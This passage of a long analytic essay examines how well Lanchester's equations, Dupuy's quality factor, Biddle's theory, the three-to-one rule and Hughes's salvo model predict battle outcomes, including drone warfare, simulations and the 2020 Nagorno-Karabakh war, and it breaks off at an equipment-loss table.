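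*On the production of victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2003) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It analyses battles from the same period, using a version of the HERO data known as CDB90, and finds that numerical superiority kept its "crucial role" throughout, as did leadership, morale and surprise. Both findings may hold, because a factor can have a real effect after allowing for the others and still predict the winner poorly by itself.

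Allowing for the others is difficult, however, because the data on leadership and morale are opinions. Helmbold and Khan describe these entries in the HERO list as "frankly judgmental". The historians who supplied them knew who had won, and it is easy to find good leadership in a victorious army. A statistical model that uses such ratings will look more accurate than it would have been before the battle. (Lawrence also says that the government made errors when it coded CDB90.)

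### What the losses show

Other studies ask how losses, rather than victories, depend on numbers. D. Willard did this in 1962 with a list of roughly 1,000 battles from 1618 to 1905, based on a historical dictionary by Gaston Bodart. He assumed that the exchange ratio depends on the ratio of the two armies' sizes, raised to some power g:

Blue's losses / Red's losses = E × (R/B)^g,

where E is the exchange ratio between armies of equal size. The value of g should be 1 under the square law, 0 under the linear law and −1 under the logarithmic law.

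Willard got values between −0.27 and −0.87, depending on how he divided up the battles, with most around −0.5. At −0.5, an army with twice its enemy's numbers loses about 40 per cent more men for each enemy casualty than it would at equal numbers. The square law predicts that it would lose half as many as at equal numbers. Willard concluded that his results did not justify using Lanchester's equations for large battles.

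Janice Fain repeated the calculation in 1977 for 60 engagements in Italy in 1943–44, in an article reprinted as the Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018). She expected a better fit because these engagements lasted only two or three days, so the troops spent more of the time fighting. Her value of g was −0.59, very close to Willard's. The correlation was only −0.26, so the ratio of numbers explained about 7 per cent of the variation in the ratio of losses. (Her text swaps the values of g for the square and linear laws, but her equation implies those given here.)

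As at Kursk, the result may depend on which troops are counted. *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) studies battles of the American Civil War and counts only the troops effectively engaged. With this count, the ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of numbers, as the square law predicts. Kirkpatrick still treats this as a limitation of the law, because it means an army's total size matters less than its ability to get its units into action.

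Helmbold looked for a measure that follows victory more closely than force ratio does. He started from the square law and worked out which side had the upper hand from the fractions of the two forces that survived. If a is the surviving fraction of the attacker and d that of the defender, the measure is

μ² = (1 − a²) / (1 − d²).

The defender has the advantage if μ is greater than 1, and the attacker if it is less. For example, if the attacker loses 10 per cent and the defender 20 per cent, μ² is 0.19/0.36, or about 0.53. This is close to the simple ratio of the two percentages, 0.5. The two values are always close when losses are small. Helmbold and Khan compared six measures and found that μ and the simple ratio were the most closely associated with victory.

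Neither can be used for a forecast, because nobody knows the losses until the battle is over. Losses would also be associated with the outcome to some extent even if they didn't decide it. For Fain's 60 engagements, HERO's historians used casualties as one of their criteria for deciding who had won. Losing armies also often suffer many of their casualties after the battle has turned against them. Yet the association was much weaker for some of the battles of the Second World War and later, and Helmbold and Khan suspected that errors in the data were the reason.

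### Dupuy's method and the quality factor

Trevor Dupuy thought that numbers predicted poorly because analysts had left out the circumstances. His method gives every weapon a score for its lethality and adds up the scores on each side. It then multiplies each total by factors for terrain, weather, season, mobility, vulnerability and posture, which means whether a force is attacking, defending in haste or holding prepared positions. Finally, it multiplies by a factor for the quality of the troops, the combat effectiveness value:

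combat power = weapon strength × circumstances × quality.

The side with more combat power should win. Suppose an attacker has a weapon score of 1,400 and a defender has 1,000, but the defender's prepared position multiplies its score by 1.5. The defender should win, by 1,500 to 1,400. If the attacker's troops are 20 per cent better, their combat power rises to 1,680 and the attacker should win.

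Dupuy estimated the quality factor by calculating a battle's expected result without it and comparing that with the actual result. If one army did better than its weapons and position could explain, he attributed the difference to quality. Fitting a separate factor to each battle would make the model match every result, but this would not show that the model can predict outcomes, because the "quality" factor would simply be the model's error in that battle.

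Dupuy's defence was that an army's quality changes slowly, so a factor estimated from some of its battles should also work for others. He put the German army's advantage over the British and Americans in the Second World War at about 20 per cent. His argument is reasonable, and it can be tested by fixing the factor first and then using it to predict the outcomes of battles that were not used to estimate it.

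Analysts at the Dupuy Institute have tested a later version of the model battle by battle, first without a quality factor and then, in some cases, with one. In at least one battle, the model reproduced the historical result only with the factor. At Edson's Ridge, on Guadalcanal, it correctly favoured the defending US Marines without the factor, and a second run with a factor of 1.5 in their favour only widened the margin. Battles where the factor was necessary are weak support for the method if the analysts added it after seeing the model fail, even though they applied it to the side they would have expected to be better. Forecasts made before a war, such as those for the Gulf War of 1991, are a more demanding test.

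Fain's article provides a separate check because it repeats her calculation with Dupuy's combat power in place of the number of men. The exponent changed from −0.59 to +0.47, so the stronger side now did better, as one would expect. But the correlation was only 0.30, which means that combat power explained about 9 per cent of the variation in the ratio of losses and was not much more useful than the number of men for predicting it.

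### Biddle's argument about force employment

The political scientist Stephen Biddle explains differently why numbers predict so badly. In his 2004 book *Military Power*, as the Dupuy Institute recounts, he sorted theories of victory into those based on numbers, technology and force employment, or how forces are used. He argued that force employment matters most.

Biddle argues that since about 1900, modern firepower has killed troops crossing open ground in large groups so quickly that extra men are of little help. Armies responded with what he calls the modern system. Attackers disperse, use cover and move in small units while other units fire to suppress the enemy. Defenders hide, spread their positions over a deep area and keep reserves behind them. Many armies never manage this, because it requires good training and junior leaders who can act on their own. An army that uses the modern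 system exposes few targets to better weapons, which are devastating against an army that doesn't.

Force employment helps determine the attrition coefficients in Lanchester's equations, so an analyst who takes those coefficients as given has assumed most of what Biddle wants to explain.

Biddle tested his theory in three ways. First, he compared battles for which it predicted a different outcome from theories based on numbers or technology. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British had far more tanks than the Germans and controlled the air, yet their attack stalled after a few miles in a deep defence. In March 1918, the Germans broke through British lines after more than three years of trench warfare, although the two sides had similar weapons. Biddle attributed this to new German tactics and a British defence that was too shallow. Second, he used statistics on battles and wars to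 show that numbers and technology are weak predictors. Third, he reran a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War in a computer simulation and found that American losses would have been much higher if the Iraqis had avoided certain basic mistakes.

The case studies have the same weakness as Dupuy's quality factor, because Biddle knew who had won when he judged how well each army had used the modern system. They also cover only three campaigns. The rival theories do badly in the statistical tests, but this doesn't prove that force employment does better, because the battle databases contain no direct measure of it. Of the three tests, only the simulation changes force employment while keeping everything else the same, but its results depend on rules that programmers wrote.

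Biddle's theory is still more useful to a forecaster than a quality factor taken from the result, because the forecaster can check before a war for things such as whether an army's units train to disperse and whether junior officers make decisions. But the theory gives no number to put into an equation, and observers can misjudge an army that has not fought recently.

### The three-to-one rule

Soldiers have long used a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. The US Army's staff manual, FM 6-0, includes it among its "historical planning ratios" and gives the defender a 50 per cent chance of winning at that ratio. The Dupuy Institute objects that nobody has shown these ratios to be valid, and that the manual is unclear about whether they refer to men, firepower or combat power.

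If the rule refers to numbers of men, the records contradict it. In the 243 battles from 1600 to 1900, most of which come from the HERO list, attackers won more than half of those fought at even odds and 9 of the 12 fought at odds between 2.5 and 3.5 to one. Attackers did worse in some campaigns. The Dupuy Institute found that American troops fighting the Germans in Italy in 1943–44 won 42 per cent of their 26 attacks at odds between about 1.2 and 1.5 to one, and 43 per cent of their 30 attacks at odds between 1.5 and about 2 to one.

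Some of the apparent support for the three-to-one rule comes from models. Helmbold and Khan quote General William DePuy, who cited army wargames in which defenders usually began to lose once the odds passed three to one. Wargame designers also know the rule, so these results may only show that they built it into the games.

The rule became politically important near the end of the Cold War, when analysts disagreed about whether NATO could stop a Soviet-led invasion of West Germany. In the journal *International Security* in 1988 and 1989, John Mearsheimer used it to argue that NATO had a good chance. In his version, the attacker needs three times the defender's combat power at the points where it tries to break through, rather than along the whole front, and he doubted that the Warsaw Pact could achieve this in enough places. Joshua Epstein replied that the rule was too vague, that attackers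 had often won with much less, and that a ratio at the start of a battle leaves out how the two sides react to their losses. In his "adaptive dynamic model", the defender can retreat to reduce its losses and the attacker can change the pace of its advance.

The battle statistics do not settle this dispute, because they are totals of all the troops on each side and the rule is about combat power at the point of attack. But Mearsheimer's version is hard to use for forecasting, because the forecaster would have to know where the attacker will concentrate and how quickly the defender will respond.

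*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (Liang and Zhong, 2025) added random variation to the square law and calculated the attacker's chance of winning when it outnumbers the defender three to one. That chance depended on the defender's effectiveness relative to the attacker's and on the share of its force that each side could lose before giving up.

The part of this result that does not involve chance is easy to check. Under the square law, three times the numbers gives nine times the fighting strength, so an attacker at three to one can expect a draw only if each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker. This holds whenever the two sides tolerate the same percentage of losses. If the attacker gives up at 30 per cent and the defender at 50 per cent, the figure falls to

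9 × (1 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.5²) = 6.12.

Below these values the attacker should win, and above them it should lose. Under the square law, then, the three-to-one rule assumes an enormous advantage for the defender. (Under the linear law, with equal tolerance for losses, the defender would have to be only three times as effective.)

Liang and Zhong find that chance makes these thresholds less sharp and that the attacker's probability of winning moves towards 50 per cent as the battle goes on. When the attacker tolerates fewer losses, the defender keeps the advantage even somewhat below 6.12. However, Liang and Zhong probably exaggerate the role of chance. Their derivation gives each soldier the loss rate of his whole force and then adds up the variation for all the soldiers, which makes the variance too large by a factor equal to the size of the force. This would also explain why army size does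 not affect the probability of winning in their model, although luck should average out in larger battles. They did not compare their results with any recorded battles.

### When armies stop fighting

Battle records give only a rough idea of the breaking points that a model needs, because losses varied widely. In the HERO list, the median loss was about 7 per cent for attackers and 12 per cent for defenders, but a sixth of defenders lost less than 3.5 per cent of their men and another sixth lost more than 36 per cent.

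These figures are not breaking points, because the winner stopped fighting before reaching its own and the loser's total may include men killed while running away.

Many wargames use a break curve, which gives the probability that a force will have given up by the time it has lost a certain percentage of its men. The program draws a breaking point at random for each side and calculates losses until one side reaches its breaking point. Weiss (1966), in *Combat Models and Historical Data*, built a similar model of the American Civil War. In his model, the chance of winning depends only on the percentage of its men that each side can lose before giving up. Helmbold and Khan note that he assumed the two sides' percentage losses stay in a fixed ratio. If an attacker loses 1 per cent of its men for every 2 per cent the defender loses, it wins as long as its breaking point is more than half the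 defender's.

Helmbold and Khan tested break curves without knowing either side's breaking point. They assumed that each side's breaking point is independent of the other's, that the same break curves apply to all battles, and that a given percentage loss for one side always goes with a particular percentage loss for the other. If all three assumptions hold, the curve relating the two sides' losses should be the same whether it is calculated from battles the attackers won or from battles the defenders won. For battles outside the Second World War, the two curves were clearly different, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

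The test does not show which assumption is wrong. The one about losses is an obvious candidate, since it requires three centuries of battles to follow the same course, and break curves might still hold without it. But there are also good reasons to doubt that an army's own losses decide when it gives up. Helmbold and Khan list other possible influences, including morale, supplies, reinforcements, the importance of the mission and how quickly the losses occur. A commander also watches the enemy, and may hold on after heavy losses if the other side seems about to give way. Each side's breaking point would then depend partly on how the fighting goes, so an analyst could not look it up before the battle.

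## How guided weapons and drones change the equations

Lanchester's equations treat fire as a steady stream of bullets or shells that the defender can't intercept. Each round has a small chance of doing a little damage, so losses build up smoothly. Guided missiles instead arrive in volleys, a single hit may disable a ship, and the defender can shoot some of them down. Attack drones are similar in some ways, but their pilots have to find a target, and each drone can usually attack only once.

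### The salvo model

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, introduced equations for missile battles between warships in a 1986 book on naval tactics. He set them out more fully in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992) and then in a journal article, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). In one volley, or salvo,

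Blue's losses = (αR − yB) / w,

where R and B are the numbers of Red and Blue units, α is the number of accurate missiles each Red unit fires, y is the number each Blue unit intercepts, and w is the number of hits it takes to disable a Blue unit. Swapping the two sides gives Red's losses. If the defence can stop more missiles than arrive, the losses are zero, and no side can lose more units than it has.

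Hughes assumed that the missiles spread evenly over the targets, that each side can reach the other, and that the defence stops every missile until the defence's limit is reached, and none after that.

If neither side can intercept missiles, numbers matter as much as they do under the square law. A fleet with twice as many ships as its enemy scores twice as many hits and spreads the hits it takes over twice as many ships, so the smaller fleet loses four times as large a share of its force. The larger fleet keeps this advantage when both sides can intercept missiles. Hughes calculated that, to match a fleet twice as large, each ship in the smaller fleet needs twice the striking power, twice the defensive power and twice the staying power (the number of hits it can take).

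The salvo model differs most from Lanchester's in how much timing matters. Hughes gave the example of three aircraft carriers fighting two, where each carrier's planes can disable one enemy carrier per strike. If both sides strike at once, the three carriers disable both opponents but lose two of their own. Under the square law they would lose only about 0.76 of a carrier, because their fire would weaken the enemy during the fight. If the three strike first, they lose nothing. If the two strike first, they leave only one opponent, which can't win.

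### Ten units against ten

Suppose each side has 10 units, each unit fires 4 accurate missiles and intercepts 3, and 2 hits disable a unit. Each side faces 40 missiles and stops 30. The other 10 get through and disable 5 units. The table shows how one side's losses change if one of the inputs differs from an analyst's estimate by 20 per cent.

| Case | Missiles arriving | Missiles the defence can stop | Units lost |
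|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Interceptions 20% lower | 40 | 24 | 8 |
| Interceptions 20% higher | 40 | 36 | 2 |
| Accurate missiles 20% fewer | 32 | 30 | 1 |
| Accurate missiles 20% more | 48 | 30 | 9 |

The losses change so much because they depend on the difference between two large numbers. In a gun battle where each unit lands one shell and shells can't be intercepted, each side would also lose 5 units, but a 20 per cent error in the number of hits would change the loss only to 4 or 6.

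Better aim can therefore make an exchange more sensitive to small errors in the inputs when attack and defence are nearly in balance, even though each missile is more predictable than a shell. But if each unit fired 8 accurate missiles instead of 4, 50 would get through, enough to disable 25 units. Each side would then lose all 10 of its units in a simultaneous exchange, even if either input were off by 20 per cent.

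Now suppose one side fires first. The other loses 5 units, and its 5 survivors fire 20 missiles at a defence that can stop 30, so the first side loses nothing. The first side then fires another 40 missiles at a defence that can stop only 15, which is more than enough to destroy the last 5 units. It has destroyed all 10 enemy units and lost none of its own, although the two forces started out identical. Even an analyst who knew every number in the table exactly would need to know which side would find and attack the other first to predict the winner.

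Hughes called such situations unstable, meaning that the side with the greater combat potential does not reliably win. He thought the risk was greatest when striking power was high compared with the number of hits a force could take. In a longer version of the equations, he multiplied each side's striking power and defences by numbers between 0 and 1 for scouting, alertness and training. In the worked example, if surprise halves the number of missiles a side can intercept, that side loses all 10 units instead of 5. Hughes admitted that analysts usually don't know what values to give these multipliers.

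In a 1990 master's thesis, Thomas Beall tested the salvo equations, along with a version for gunfire, on 14 naval battles of the two world wars. The equations described the battles fairly well when he put in which ships had actually fought, when they opened fire, what they aimed at and how often they hit. Few of these facts are known before a battle. Hughes concluded that without them the "predictive power a priori is nil", however complex the model. He recommended using his own equations to compare ship designs and tactics.

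### Chance and wrong inputs

Hughes's basic salvo model gives one result for each set of inputs. *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (Armstrong, 2005) lets the number of accurate missiles, the number of interceptions and the damage from each hit vary at random. In one example, 6 ships fight 6, each firing 4 accurate missiles and intercepting 2 on average, and it takes 2 hits to disable a ship. Hughes's model predicts that both fleets will certainly be destroyed. With chance included, this happens only 29 per cent of the time. Each side has a 25 per cent chance of being the only one with ships left, and there is a 21 per cent chance that both do.

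In another example, with more powerful ships, 7 ships always beat 6 in the fixed model but win only 67 per cent of the time in the random one. The two models differed most when the fleets were nearly equal, which is when people most want a forecast, and agreed closely when one side had a large advantage.

Armstrong's formulas suggest that the result of the ten-against-ten battle is very uncertain. Suppose that each unit launches 8 missiles and attempts 6 interceptions, each with an even chance of success, so that it averages 4 accurate missiles and 3 interceptions. Suppose also that damage varies as in his first example. The average loss is still about 5 units, but in 90 per cent of cases it ranges from almost none to all 10.

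This kind of uncertainty shrinks in larger battles because good and bad luck average out. With 100 units on each side, the average loss is 50 and the same range runs from about 34 to 66. Misjudging the quality of the defence has the same proportional effect however large the two forces are. If the analyst is wrong about interceptions by 20 per cent, a side loses on average about 20 or 80 per cent of its units instead of 50.

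Luck also doesn't average out when one cause affects many missiles at once, such as a jammer that works against all of them. Armstrong later compared his formulas with a computer simulation in 486 scenarios. The formulas generally matched the simulation very well, even for small battles, but less well when the missiles tended to succeed or fail together.

Armstrong also found that uncertainty helps the weaker fleet. It has a better chance in rough weather, with experimental technology and unusual tactics, while the stronger fleet should look for calm weather and use weapons it knows well. A commander who sees that the equations favour the enemy therefore has a good reason to fight in a way that makes the equations unreliable.

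### When the hard part is finding the target

Whether the square law or the linear law applies depends on whether a shooter's score falls as targets become scarce. Das, Sati and Gupta (2026), in *Aggregate Combat Modeling Using High-Resolution Simulation*, use a formula that covers both cases:

Blue's losses per unit of time = r × R × [1 − (1 − P)^B].

P is the chance that a Red shooter can see a particular Blue unit and has identified it as a target. The part in square brackets is the chance that the shooter has at least one target.

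If P is 1 per cent, a Red shooter has a target about 63 per cent of the time when there are 100 Blue units, but only about 10 per cent of the time when there are 10. Red's kill rate therefore falls steeply as Blue shrinks, roughly as it does under the linear law. If better surveillance raises P to 50 per cent, the shooter almost always has a target in both cases, and the square law applies even though Red's weapons have not changed. The improvement raises Red's kill rate about tenfold against the last 10 units, but only by a little over half against the original 100.

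Often only one side has trouble finding targets. Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, considered guerrillas who can see the soldiers they are shooting at, while the soldiers fire into the area where the guerrillas are hiding. If Blue is the army and R₀ is the number of guerrillas at the start,

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB × (R/R₀).

As the guerrillas' numbers fall, more of the army's fire hits empty ground. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, interpret the same equations in another way. The army knows where every guerrilla was at the start but can't tell which ones it has already killed, so it keeps firing at the dead. The battle is a draw when

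bB₀² = 2rR₀².

The model still squares each side's starting numbers, but an army that cannot see the results of its fire has to kill twice as fast as it would if it could see them, or have about 41 per cent more soldiers.

Decoys increase this penalty. If the guerrillas put out two decoys for every real position, the army needs six times the kill rate it would need with full information.

Kress and MacKay earlier asked how much partial information is worth in *Bits or shots in combat?* (2014). In their equation, the army directs some of its fire only at live targets and spreads the rest over all the original positions, whether or not anyone is still there. Atkinson and colleagues' parity formula for this case gives the following results.

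| Share of fire directed only at live targets | Rate of killing needed, compared with full information |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.23 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The first quarter removes more than half of the penalty, and the last quarter removes only a tenth. This agrees with the general conclusion of Atkinson and colleagues that an army should prefer more units or better weapons to better targeting, unless its targeting is poor. A drone that films the target after a strike can supply the information that Deitchman's army lacks. But in this model the drone can at most double the army's effectiveness, unless it also helps to find hidden units or recognise decoys.

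These handicaps can add up. Atkinson and colleagues describe an attacker who can't tell which defenders are dead, can bring only a third of his force into action at a time, and will give up after losing three-quarters of it. He needs about twice the defender's numbers, or four times the effectiveness, for a draw. They suggest such handicaps may explain the three-to-one rule.

Surveillance is especially dangerous to an army that has relied on hiding. MacKay points out that tanks in scattered, disguised positions can force the enemy to fire at areas instead of individual targets. If the enemy later learns to aim at individual tanks, the same positions may leave the tanks divided, and they need to regroup quickly. The tanks can also try to hide better, which lowers P again.

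The salvo model also has a version for hidden targets. *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* (Armstrong, 2015) describes earlier work on ships fighting truck-mounted missile launchers, which can't defend themselves or survive much damage but are hard to see from the sea.

Information has always been hard to fit into such calculations. In *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks*, Washburn called his profession's ability to measure information's contribution "still primitive" and said analysts were not good at deciding whether information was more important than firepower. The formulas above can be used to calculate what a given amount of information would be worth, but not to predict how much an army will have.

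### Replacing losses and drones

A soldier can keep firing for the whole battle, but most attack drones fly only one attack. They are therefore more like ammunition than like soldiers, and a long war depends less on how many a side has at the start than on how many arrive each day. If Red has enough pilots and targets to use all its drones, then

dB/dt = m − hD,

where D is the number of drones Red receives each day, h is the share of them that disable a Blue unit, and m is the number of replacements Blue receives each day. The sizes of the two armies don't appear in this equation at all. They matter only when Red runs short of pilots or Blue units become hard to find, in which case some drones go unused or h falls.

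Davis (2025) reports in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that Ukraine could afford to make four million drones a year, or nearly 11,000 a day. One Ukrainian company made more than 30,000 a month when total US production of 155-millimetre artillery shells was 50,000 a month. If all four million were attack drones and 2 per cent disabled a target, the enemy would lose about 220 units a day, or about 440 at a 4 per cent success rate. A forecast therefore needs the success rate as well as production figures, and the success rate changes over time. Davis reports that both sides in Ukraine have often adapted to each other's jamming and countermeasures in less than 12 weeks.

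Attrition models rarely include production. *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units* (2020) comes fairly close by adding units that support the fighting groups, with the Syrian civil war as an example of a conflict where such support mattered. It is simple, however, to add a constant flow of replacements to the square-law equations. If both sides' units are equally effective and each disables k enemy units per day,

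dB/dt = m − kR and dR/dt = n − kB,

where n is Red's daily replacements. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that, in a fight to the finish, Blue wins if

B₀ + m/k > R₀ + n/k.

Daily replacements thus help a side as much as starting with a larger army would, and they help more when the fighting is slow.

Suppose that in the same battle between 1,000 Blue and 700 Red units, Red receives 4 new units a day and Blue receives none. If each unit disables 0.02 enemy units per day, Red's replacements are worth 200 extra units. Red therefore counts as 900, and Blue wins after about 68 days with 587 units left. If each unit disables only 0.01 per day, the replacements are worth 400 units and Red counts as 1,100. Blue still leads by about 430 units to 360 after 120 days, but Red wins after about 224 days.

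When the sides replace their losses, an analyst who misjudges the pace of the fighting by a factor of two can predict the wrong winner, whereas without replacements the same analyst could still predict the right one. Watching the first months would not help much, because the eventual loser can be ahead for more than half of the war.

Defenders also use up their weapons. Davis compares the US Navy's SM-3 interceptor, which costs more than $15 million, with the Houthi drones used to attack shipping in the Red Sea, which cost between $2,000 and $20,000. The interceptor costs at least 750 times as much as the most expensive of these drones.

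The basic salvo equations assume that a defender can intercept the same number of missiles in every salvo. Suppose instead that the 10 units in the worked example carry only 12 interceptors each and use 3 per salvo. Four salvos of 30 cheap drones do no damage but use up all the interceptors. A fifth salvo of 20 accurate drones then disables all 10 units. A model fitted to the losses in the first four salvos would have predicted none in the fifth.

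### Davis's two zones

Davis, a US Army colonel, argues that soldiers in a war with cheap drones need both Hughes's equations and Lanchester's, but in different situations. Where enemy drones can watch and reach troops, a large group attracts more sensors and more attacks, so Davis thinks Hughes's equations apply and troops should stay spread out. Once the troops have suppressed the enemy's drones, he thinks Lanchester's laws apply and the troops should gather quickly, attack in strength and scatter again before the drones return.

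Concentrating a force can increase the losses it inflicts under the square law, but not under the linear law. In *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields*, Slavík and Švígler (2026) worked out how a commander should divide his force between several battlefields. Suppose he has 100 units and faces two enemy groups of 100, with all units equally effective. Under the square law, if he sends 50 against each group, his force destroys only about 27 enemy units before it is gone. If he sends all 100 against one group, they destroy the whole group. Under the linear law, he destroys 100 enemy units either way.

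But the square law favours large groups partly because it assumes a fixed number of enemy shooters, so a larger group spreads the same fire over more units. Small drones can now reach more than 30 kilometres, according to Davis, and their pilots can all attack the same group without moving. The number of shooters then grows with the size of the target, and concentrating loses much of its advantage. This supports Davis's advice, but Lanchester's equations could represent this effect with a different number of shooters, without the salvo model.

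Hughes's equations don't always favour spreading out, either. In the worked example, 10 units together can stop a salvo of 30 missiles. If they split into two groups of 5 and the enemy fires all 30 at one group, 15 get through and disable the whole group. Hughes wrote that concentrating for defence makes sense when defences are strong enough. Spreading out helps if it makes units harder to find or if defences are too weak to matter. Both may be true of infantry under drone attack, but neither follows from the salvo model.

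It's also doubtful whether drone attacks come in salvos. U.S. Naval Institute's *punching combats equations* (1991) recounts the first law of salvo warfare by Hughes's student Jeffrey Cares, which is that salvos are separate pulses of combat power and should not be treated as continuous attrition. A missile boat that launches everything at once produces such a pulse, but hundreds of pilots who each fly one drone at a time, all day and along a whole front, produce something closer to a stream. This matters because only a pulse can overwhelm a defence that has a fixed limit per salvo. In the worked example, 40 missiles at once disable 5 units, but the same 40 in four separate salvos of 10 disable none. Davis admits that the line between continuous fire and salvos is not always clear.

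In one of his examples, Davis calculates that a drone pilot can attack an approaching tank six times before the tank's gun is within range. But Hughes's equations assume that each side can reach the other, an assumption Davis quotes when he describes the zone. The equations may suit two drone units hunting each other, but they don't suit a fight in which the tank can't fire back.

Davis does not test his argument on data. Testing it would require records of how many drones each side sent at a time, how many the other side stopped and what the rest hit. If the salvo model is right, losses should stay low until the defence reaches its limit and then rise sharply, but if the attacks are a stream, losses should rise in proportion to the number of drones from the start.

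Even if Davis is right about the two zones, a forecaster would still need to know when troops will move from one to the other. The close assault begins once the attackers have suppressed the enemy's drones, and it must end before the drones return. The result of the attack may depend mainly on the length of that interval, which neither set of equations gives.

### Battles in which the assumptions can be controlled

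Simulations let researchers set who can see whom and how well each weapon works, then run the same battle many times. The results can show whether simple equations still work when the fighting is more complicated than the equations assume, but they can't show that real battles follow the same rules.

Cares ran 275 missile battles between ships of a single class in a Navy wargame without human players, and compared the results with the salvo model. One main reason they differed was that several ships fired at the same target, which wasted missiles. The basic equations assume this never happens.

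Das and colleagues tested Lanchester-type equations on a detailed simulation of a desert battle in which a squadron of tanks attacked a smaller force of tanks, armoured vehicles and infantry. The program calculated when each vehicle saw, hit and destroyed another. The researchers ran the battle 500 times and estimated the attrition coefficients from the recorded times of the losses. The newest work they cite is from 2006, so the research is probably much older than its publication date.

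The equations gave average losses of 7.23 for the attacker and 3.09 for the defender, compared with 8.06 and 3.13 in the simulation. Das and colleagues concluded that neither difference was significant, using a 1 per cent threshold. The difference for the attacker, with a reported p-value of 0.013, would be significant at the more common 5 per cent level.

This is still a much closer match than anyone has found for Kursk or the Ardennes, but the coefficients were fitted to simulations of the same battle. They were also hard to estimate, even with hundreds of repetitions and a complete record of every loss. Four standard statistical methods gave values for one coefficient ranging from 0.0020 to 0.0069. Historians have only one run of each battle and a much worse record of the losses.

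In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated a swarm of drones flying at a valuable target while a second swarm tried to stop them. Each drone attacks the nearest enemy, and its chance of killing that enemy in a given moment falls with distance. The researchers varied the number of drones, their rates of fire and the range of their weapons, and recorded the share of attackers that survived.

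In the simulation, the number of defenders needed rose in proportion to the number of attackers and to the attackers' relative rate of fire raised to the power of about 0.6. This power would be 0.5 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. Doubling the attackers' relative rate of fire therefore increases the number of defenders needed by about 52 per cent in the simulation, compared with 41 per cent under the square law and 100 per cent under the linear law. The swarms come fairly close to the square law, as one would expect, because every drone can always locate the nearest enemy.

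Two other results would have been hard to predict from Lanchester's equations. When the range of the defenders' weapons was below a certain threshold, the attacking swarm became as effective as one 10 to 100 times its size. This threshold was not built into the weapons, whose effect fell smoothly with distance. Clark and colleagues think it probably depends on how far the attackers try to stay from the defenders. In another run, 40 attackers fought 40 defenders with identical weapons, and the attackers destroyed every defender and then the target, although a formula based on numbers and weapons would have predicted an even fight. The only difference between the swarms was that the attackers had instructions to fly around the defenders.

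Clark and colleagues stress that their results describe the simulation, and that nobody has yet checked them against real drones. A planner could use the formula to compare two drone designs, but only against an enemy who flies by the same rules as the simulated one.

The biologists Nicola Plowes and Eldridge Adams staged fights between fire ant groups of different sizes. They reported in 2005 that a group's fighting ability rose roughly in proportion to its numbers, as under Lanchester's linear law, and that deaths did not follow his square law. This agrees with Lanchester's reasoning about swordsmen, because ants fight by grappling at close quarters.

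In 2023, Samuel Lymbery, Bruce Webber and Raphael Didham pitted small armies of strong soldiers against large armies of weak ones in the computer game *Age of Empires II*, and found that the strong soldiers did better on battlefields with obstacles than on open ground. They then put large Australian meat ants in with smaller Argentine ants, and fewer meat ants died where there were obstacles. Obstacles stop the larger army from surrounding its enemies, so fewer of its members can fight at once. Atkinson and colleagues describe a human example from Lebanon in 1982, where 6 Syrian tanks held off 30 Israeli ones because the terrain forced the Israelis into a single column and only the first tank could fight.

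## What the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020 shows

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region in the South Caucasus that other countries recognise as part of Azerbaijan. Ethnic Armenians, with Armenia's support, had controlled it and the surrounding districts since a war in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and won in 44 days. It published so many videos of its drone strikes that the war became the standard example for people who think drones now decide battles.

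### The forces and the 44 days

Azerbaijan had about 67,000 people in its armed forces and Armenia about 42,000. Nagorno-Karabakh had its own army of about 40,000 men, according to *44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh*. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that Armenia and Azerbaijan spent about the same on defence in 2000. By 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion a year and Armenia $638 million.

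Azerbaijan spent some of that money on armed drones, including the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a reusable aircraft that fires small guided missiles from 8 to 10 kilometres away. It also had Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it and explode.

According to *Nagorno-Karabakh* (Watling, 2021), Azerbaijan's offensive began badly. Its forces took a few villages, but the front then stabilised and Armenian anti-tank missiles destroyed many of their vehicles. Meanwhile, drones and artillery were hitting Armenian forces far behind the front. By the third week, the Armenians were running short of ammunition and their reinforcements were not getting through. The Azerbaijanis made little progress in the mountainous north but advanced quickly in the south, and on 8 November they took the town of Shusha, which opened the way to the regional capital.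 A Russian-brokered truce two days later gave Azerbaijan large parts of the territory, and it took the rest in 2023.

### Equipment and deaths

Oryx (2020), a group of open-source researchers, listed every vehicle and weapon whose loss they could confirm from a photograph or video. The table combines some of their categories.

| Type | Armenian losses | Of which captured | Azerbaijani losses | Armenian losses per Azerbaijani loss |
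|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 255 | 103 | 62 | 4.1 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 82 | 48 | 72 | 1.1 |
| Guns and rocket launchers | 363 | 118 | 2 | 182 |
| Surface-to-air missile systems | 39 | 5 | 1 | 39 |
| Trucks, jeeps and similar | 737 | 387 | 46 | 16 |
| All equipment | 1,676 | 796 | 243 | 6.9 |

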